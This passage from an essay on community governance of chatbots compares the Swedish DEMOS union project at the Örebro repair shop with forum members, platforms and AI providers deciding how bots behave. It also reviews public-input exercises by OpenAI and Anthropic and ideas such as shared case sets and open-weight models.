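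Many of those invited will decline. If one in four accepts, moderators have to invite 48 people to fill 12 places. Those who accept probably care more about the forum than those who don't, but the panel is still likely to be more varied than the group of people who happen to open the proposal page. Its members would need a short explanation of what the bot can do, and they should judge the cases before seeing how the regulars voted.

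A panel of current members cannot include people who have left. Moderators could switch a bot's greeting on and off in alternate weeks and compare how many newcomers post a second time. This would show an effect even on people who never explain why they left. However, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 30% in the share who post again, a server needs about 350 newcomers with the greeting and 350 without it. Small communities will have to ask people why they are leaving, and most will probably not reply.

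Finally, a community can give each of the bot's tasks an expiry date, so that the bot stops performing a task unless members renew it after, say, six months. If 5% of members leave each month, about a quarter of the original members will have left by then, so the renewal decision should include people who were not there for the first vote. It also gives members who have put up with an irritating bot a chance to say so without having to campaign against a feature that a regular member likes.

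Regular reviews could become tedious. The gaming offshoot deployed 17 tasks in five days, and reviewing each twice a year would mean about three reviews a month. Members could let old jokes expire without discussion and spend their time reviewing tasks that address newcomers or respond to people who are upset.

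## Who learns from whom, and who has the final say?

A panel of forum members can decide whether a bot keeps its greeting, but not what the platform lets the bot do or how the provider trains the model. Local unions in Sweden had a similar problem in the 1970s, when head offices and consultants designed the computer systems installed in their workshops. Researchers on the DEMOS project, which began in 1975 and ran for four years, looked for ways a local union could influence such systems. They worked with unions at a newspaper, a metal factory, a department store and a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. Ehn, who took part, uses the repair shop as his example.

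### The repair shop in Örebro

In 1974, the State Railways told the State Employees' Union that it would introduce a computer-based planning system called ISA-KLAR in its workshops. The union had ended piecework at the repair shop, and management hoped the system would help it reorganise the work and issue orders automatically.

Management formed project groups, each with at least one union representative. The groups interviewed workers about how they did their jobs and divided the answers into small steps. They combined these with a database of standard times for basic movements, compiled from several large companies. ISA-KLAR could then print step-by-step instructions, for example to get two tools, go to the carriage, crawl into position, remove the cotter pin, and remove the washer and bolt. The repairers and their representatives had contributed to a system that would prescribe each step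 of the repairers' work.

After two years of this, the union turned to DEMOS, and in March 1976 it set up its own investigation group with 14 participants. At first the union wanted the researchers only to check the times that ISA-KLAR would allow for each task. After discussion, the union and the researchers agreed that the timings mattered less than the threat to the repairers' skills, and they widened the investigation to all of production planning. Members of an online community could make the same mistake by working on the wording of a bot's replies without asking whether it should reply at all.

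The group reported that fixed monthly wages had been good for solidarity and the quality of repairs. The main problems were poor planning, an uneven flow of work, draughty premises, and time lost looking for tools and spare parts, and solving them did not require a computer that timed each movement.

Union representatives in management's project groups demanded that the railway solve these problems first. Ehn calls their chances of influencing anything there "more or less illusory". Management and its consultants kept developing ISA-KLAR through technical discussions, and the question of who should plan the work never reached the agenda.

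The union's investigation group concluded that ISA-KLAR had to stop until the union and management agreed on its design and use. The national union supported this conclusion, and management officially accepted it. Management then appointed new planning groups, each with two repair workers, a supervisor and a production technician. The union chose the workers from its own investigation group, and in practice they did the design work. They proposed that every repairer should learn all the tasks, from dismantling to final installation, and that teams should plan their own work. They believed these proposals showed that the shop could run well without ISA-KLAR. A technical specialist checked the proposals and made only minor changes.

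In 1978, the local union drew on the experience to make demands for future projects. It wanted to negotiate a project's terms before work began, approve the design methods, and receive training. It also wanted resources for a parallel investigation, with the cost counted as part of the investment.

For Ehn, the most important requirement for taking part in design is a "parallel and independent process of accumulation of knowledge" by the union. He also thinks a clear division between the roles of union and management makes cooperation possible, because each side knows whom the other represents.

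The case does not show how much the union's knowledge achieved by itself, because the Co-Determination Act came into force in January 1977, halfway through the investigation, and gave the union a legal right to negotiate while it was learning what to ask for. The DEMOS researchers did no long-term follow-up. A 1988 report on a later project at the State Railways credits the union's perspective and the agreement on computer systems, but also a dialogue with a new managing director who largely shared the union's view of efficient organisation.

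Ehn also distrusts the freedom workers had in factories that the Swedish employers' confederation promoted from 1975. Groups of workers controlled their own part of the shop floor, but the division of power above them stayed the same, and he thinks management's overall control grew stronger as a result. A community that can choose its bot's jokes and tone, within limits that others set, may have the same kind of freedom. The comparison is imperfect, because forum members can leave, or do without a bot, much more easily than a repairer can give up a job.

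### Who controls which part of a bot

| Who | What they decide | What members can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Members | The wording of the prompt, the cases and the votes | Decide directly, if administrators let them |
| Administrators | Who can edit the prompt, which channels the bot can use, and whether it stays | Persuade them, or leave |
| The bot's developer or operator | What the model receives, which model the bot uses, and what the bot can do besides writing | Ask for a change, or choose another bot |
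| The platform | What any bot may read and do | Complain, or move elsewhere |
| The model provider | How the model behaves by default, its firm limits, and when to withdraw a version | Use another model, if the operator allows it |

Suppose the members of the cycling forum vote that the bot should calm people with a private note instead of a public remark. The prompt can instruct the model to write such a note, but the developer has to add code that delivers it. The platform must allow bots to message members privately, and an administrator has to give this bot permission. Any of the three can block the change, even if every member voted for it.

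The provider's part is the hardest to see. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave and whose instructions take priority. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) divides the document's content into hard rules and defaults. Developers and users cannot override the hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, for example on contributing to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm. Defaults apply until someone gives a different instruction. Hints in the conversation can also change some defaults, such as those on tone, but only an explicit instruction can change those on truthfulness and objectivity. A community's prompt would normally count as the developer's instructions, and a message in the channel as a user's.

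OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026, but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the order of authority is essentially the same and that the Spec is still the only source of instructions at the highest level. The update also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, which helps a community that wants its bot to talk like a cowboy, but not one whose wishes conflict with a hard rule. Suppose a forum of licensed firework makers wants its bot to check members' mixtures for dangerous combinations. The model might refuse, because a rule against helping people make explosives has to work for everyone who uses the model. The firework makers know more about the subject than most people, but they cannot vote on the rule.

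Defaults also give the provider influence even when nobody has broken a rule. When the forum writes "calm heated arguments" in its prompt without describing what calm sounds like, the model falls back on habits from its training. Members can correct the habits they notice, but they might mistake a slightly apologetic tone, or a preference for treating both sides of a quarrel as equally at fault, for neutrality.

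### When outsiders design the bot

Many communities install a third-party bot, made by neither them nor the platform, and never write a prompt. Community Data Science Collective's *Adopting “third-party” end-user bots for managing online communities on platforms* summarises interviews with 16 leaders of Discord communities about how they chose and used such bots, the most popular of which run in millions of communities. Interviewees were unsure whether they could trust a developer to keep a bot online, respond to problems and take care of sensitive information.

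Leaders asked one another for advice. They recommended bots, compared developers' reputations and helped each other with settings. One also considered the developer's values. With this help, people who said they had no technical background learned to run bots with code-like settings. The collective suggests that the company of others made the work more enjoyable, and ordinary members sometimes joined in.

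Like the Örebro investigation group, these networks let leaders learn from people who had nothing to sell them. But the leaders mainly learned to choose well among existing bots. When no single bot suited them, they combined functions from several. The shared advice also limited what they looked for, because it gave them fixed ideas about which kinds of bots existed and what each was for.

A study of more than 2,000 bot requests on a Reddit forum found that outsiders who build a bot on request often misunderstand what the community wants. Kuo and colleagues, who cite the study, add that these developers tend to leave once the bot is finished, so they do not see how it affects the community and cannot correct it.

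A bot that follows a community's own prompt avoids part of this problem, because the people who write the instructions know the community and stay to see the results, but its underlying model is still a third-party product.

### Can someone stand in for the absent makers?

Unlike UTOPIA's designers, the DEMOS researchers had not built the system they were studying, ISA-KLAR. They could not alter it, but they could explain it to the people who would have to work with it. Participatory design has therefore dealt before with systems whose makers were absent, and a volunteer who knows language models could help a forum much as DEMOS helped the union. In the Botender trial, such a person could have corrected members' misunderstandings about votes and memory.

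A good tool could do some of this too. When a member proposes a task that depends on earlier messages, the tool could show the bot failing and explain why.

The model's makers learn nothing about the forum from either the volunteer or the tool. A volunteer can use what they learn about the members to improve the prompt, which is enough if the problem is a single local insult such as "nice helmet". But if the model regularly mistakes irony for anger in the members' language, the volunteer can add examples to the prompt for months, and the makers, who could address the weakness in training, may never hear about it.

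Members could agree to send the provider their saved cases, with verdicts and reasons. OpenAI lists public reports of confusing wording, difficult cases and failures among the regular reasons for changing its Spec, so the members' reports might have some effect. They would still contain only what members thought to write down, which was the weakness of UTOPIA's interviews. To test whether the provider's staff had learned anything, researchers could ask them to predict the forum's verdicts on new cases before and after reading the saved ones.

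A facilitator can also bring the makers into the discussion. In *From theory to practice* (2025), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a human rights organisation, describes its attempt to do this with Discord. The discussions concerned the models that Discord's safety team builds to flag and moderate abuse and harassment, especially where teenagers are involved. ECNL met digital rights experts in Amsterdam in June 2024 and campaigners from the Global Majority (roughly Africa, Asia and Latin America) in Lisbon in September. Specialists in AI and moderation met at Discord's head office in October. An online consultation with young people and a session in Taipei followed in early 2025.

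ECNL found it valuable to deal with engineers, lawyers and product staff as well as the public policy department, because the engineers, lawyers and product staff talked openly about technical limits and trade-offs. The work also began before Discord had settled the design, so participants had more room to influence it but less to look at. Participants in the first UTOPIA discussions similarly had no equipment to try.

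Charitable foundations paid for ECNL's time, while Discord covered travel, venues and payments to participants. This gave ECNL some independence, although it admits that relying on the company for resources created an imbalance. ECNL could make recommendations but not decisions. It reports that its input influenced several product areas, but it doesn't name a specific change to a model. It did not set out to audit Discord. By Kensing's requirements for participation, the project did well on information and an independent position, and poorly on a share in the decisions. The people consulted were mostly experts, campaigners and selected young people, and did not represent particular servers.

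### How laboratories ask the public

Model providers have too many users to invite to meetings, so they have tried surveys and online votes instead. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults voted on short statements about how an AI system should behave, and could add their own. Researchers edited the popular statements into a constitution, a set of written principles for training a model, and trained an experimental model on it. This model showed less social bias in a standard test than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic did not adopt the public's constitution for its products, but later took a principle on disability rights from it.

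Participants in that exercise judged abstract statements. Two years later, OpenAI used concrete cases, which is closer to the Scandinavian approach. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four replies to each prompt, explained the ranking, and wrote criteria for a good reply. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the replies.

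To compare these rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a language model rank the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% doesn't measure support for the Spec alone, because the model had already been trained on human preferences, and that training might explain part of the agreement.

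OpenAI then tried two ways of turning disagreements into new wording:

- In the automated version, a model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to people's.
- In the version led by a person, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them.

In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated version missed this. But the researcher's method takes more time and would become impractical with many more participants.

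OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They also considered matters that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as whether a more permissive rule could make mass political manipulation easier. That is a good reason to have reviewers, but OpenAI acknowledges that nobody asked the participants whether the final wording reflected their views. It also states that proposals were less likely to succeed the higher up the order of authority they went. Public input therefore had the least effect on the rules that a community cannot change with a prompt.

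The October 2026 Spec puts everything under five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. This question came with the finished text, whereas Norway's data agreement gave shop stewards early notice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

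Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new versions line by line, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. If he is right, the document could use more cases chosen because people might disagree about them, like those the encyclopedia's editors and Botender's members worked with. OpenAI already has many such cases in the 2025 rankings.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and mentions contributors inside and outside the company, along with several Claude models. In March, Anthropic published the results of a much larger exercise, in which nearly 81,000 users described how they used AI and what they hoped and feared from it. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) says they came from 159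 countries and quotes a worker in Colombia who had been able to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. Answers like this help a company understand what people value in their lives, but are less useful for deciding what a model should say to two members who are insulting each other's bicycles.

| Exercise | Who took part | What they judged or described | What came of it | Who decided |
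|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 American adults | Written principles | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Four replies to each prompt | Some changes to the Spec | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| OpenAI's request for comments, October 2026 | Anyone who responds | The published Spec | Too early to tell | OpenAI |
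| Anthropic's interviews, 2026 | Nearly 81,000 Claude users | Their own uses, hopes and fears | Findings for the company's research and products | Anthropic |
| Discord and ECNL, 2024–25 | Experts, campaigners and young people | Early plans for moderation models | Influence on several product areas, according to ECNL | Discord |

A company had the final say in every row of the table, and usually did under the Co-Determination Act too. But the Swedish unions could insist on talks, and they were still there the following year to ask what had happened. The people who ranked OpenAI's replies did so separately and had no organisation to question the result for them.

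### Participation washing and the participatory ceiling

The researcher Mona Sloane and colleagues use "participation washing" for projects that are presented as participatory but take from communities without giving them power. As Elmqvist and colleagues summarise it, Sloane's group distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. OpenAI's participants did work by ranking replies and took part in a consultation, but they did not gain the lasting share in decisions that participation as justice would require.

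The warning also applies to the suggestion that forums send their saved cases to a provider. Members would be doing unpaid testing for a company that might use the results to improve a product it sells to everyone. They could ask for something in return, such as a written answer to each group of cases or several months' notice before the provider withdraws a model.

Abeba Birhane and colleagues argue that the people most affected by an AI system should be at the centre of its development. Elmqvist and colleagues sympathise but find that this work lacks concrete methods for involving those people. They also complain that most participatory AI projects start only after developers have made the main technical decisions.

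Harini Suresh and colleagues think the difficulty lies partly in the models themselves. They describe a "participatory ceiling" on how much control a community can have over a foundation model. In the firework makers' case, for example, the provider can let each forum choose its own tone, but a hard rule on explosives has to cover both the licensed firework maker and the angry teenager, so any one group will have little influence on it.

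#### Shared local layers

Suresh and colleagues propose layers between the general model and individual applications, where organisations in one field can take part more fully. Two hundred cycling forums, for example, could maintain a shared set of cases about safety advice, medical questions and harassment, and test every new model on it. Each forum would add its own tone and jokes. Together, the forums might also be a large enough customer for a provider to respond to. Elmqvist and colleagues call such layers organisational workarounds and object that they lack a proper design process. A federation of forums could supply one by holding workshops on its shared cases. It would still need to avoid becoming another distant body that decides for members it never meets.

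The developer of a popular third-party bot might bargain on behalf of even more communities. But developers have their own costs and customers to consider, and communities do not elect them.

#### Open-weight models

The developers of an open-weight model publish the billions of numbers that make it up, so other people can run it on their own machines and train it further. A community that runs such a model can keep the same version for as long as it likes. It can also train the model on cases the community has judged, which changes the model's behaviour more directly than a prompt does.

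This moves control closer to the members without necessarily giving it to them. Somebody has to pay for the computer and know how to run it, and that person may end up with more power than the administrators have now. The members also had no say in the original training, and much of its effect on the model will remain. Further training can weaken the developer's safety limits, leaving volunteers to deal with harm that a company's staff would otherwise handle. The arrangement is probably not worth the effort for a bot that posts jokes, but a large community with unusual needs and a few engineers might decide differently.

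#### Agreements with those who buy or host the model

Unions negotiate with employers, and an employer who buys an AI system can put conditions in the contract. The data agreements likewise bound the companies that used computer systems, not the manufacturers. More recently, the Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement with the Hollywood studios barred companies from requiring writers to use AI. The agreement governs how employers may use the models but does not change the models themselves.

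Online volunteers have no employer, and the platform is the nearest equivalent. In June 2023, moderators closed thousands of Reddit communities to protest against new charges for outside apps. Reddit exempted some apps for people with disabilities but kept the charges. The moderators were organised and understood the technology well, but no agreement obliged the company to negotiate with them.

Governments could create such an obligation. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argues that regulating the contents of documents like Anthropic's conflicts with the US First Amendment's protection of free speech. But the Co-Determination Act required negotiation without prescribing what a computer system should do. A law could likewise require large providers to consult users' organisations before changing a model's firm limits. It might meet fewer objections because it would regulate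 procedure rather than content, though American courts have not had to decide this. It would also raise the question of which organisations could speak for the users.

Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, makes a more ambitious proposal for a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments. Such an assembly could suit her subject, how fast companies should develop powerful models, but it would be far too large for deciding how a bot should greet newcomers.

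### Fifty-three union members

Researchers have also returned to unions, the tradition's original partners. *Enacting Utopias* (2026), a conference paper listed at Aarhus University in Denmark, reports on workshops held with a union and 53 of its members. The workshops aimed to build the members' AI skills and knowledge, and their ability to act on both, so that they could make informed decisions and place demands on how AI enters their work. The researchers offer the workshop format for others to use, and argue that participatory design should do more to help people influence how AI reaches their workplaces.

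Knowledge comes first and demands afterwards, which is the order that worked in Örebro. This also partly avoids the problem of the absent model makers, because members can put many of their demands to an employer, about which tasks the system may perform, who checks its output, and what records it keeps of them. A workshop is much shorter than the repairers' 15-month investigation, so members may need further help when an employer's consultants raise technical details. Researchers could follow the 53 members for a year or two and record which demands they made, which ones their employers accepted, and whether colleagues who had not attended made similar demands.
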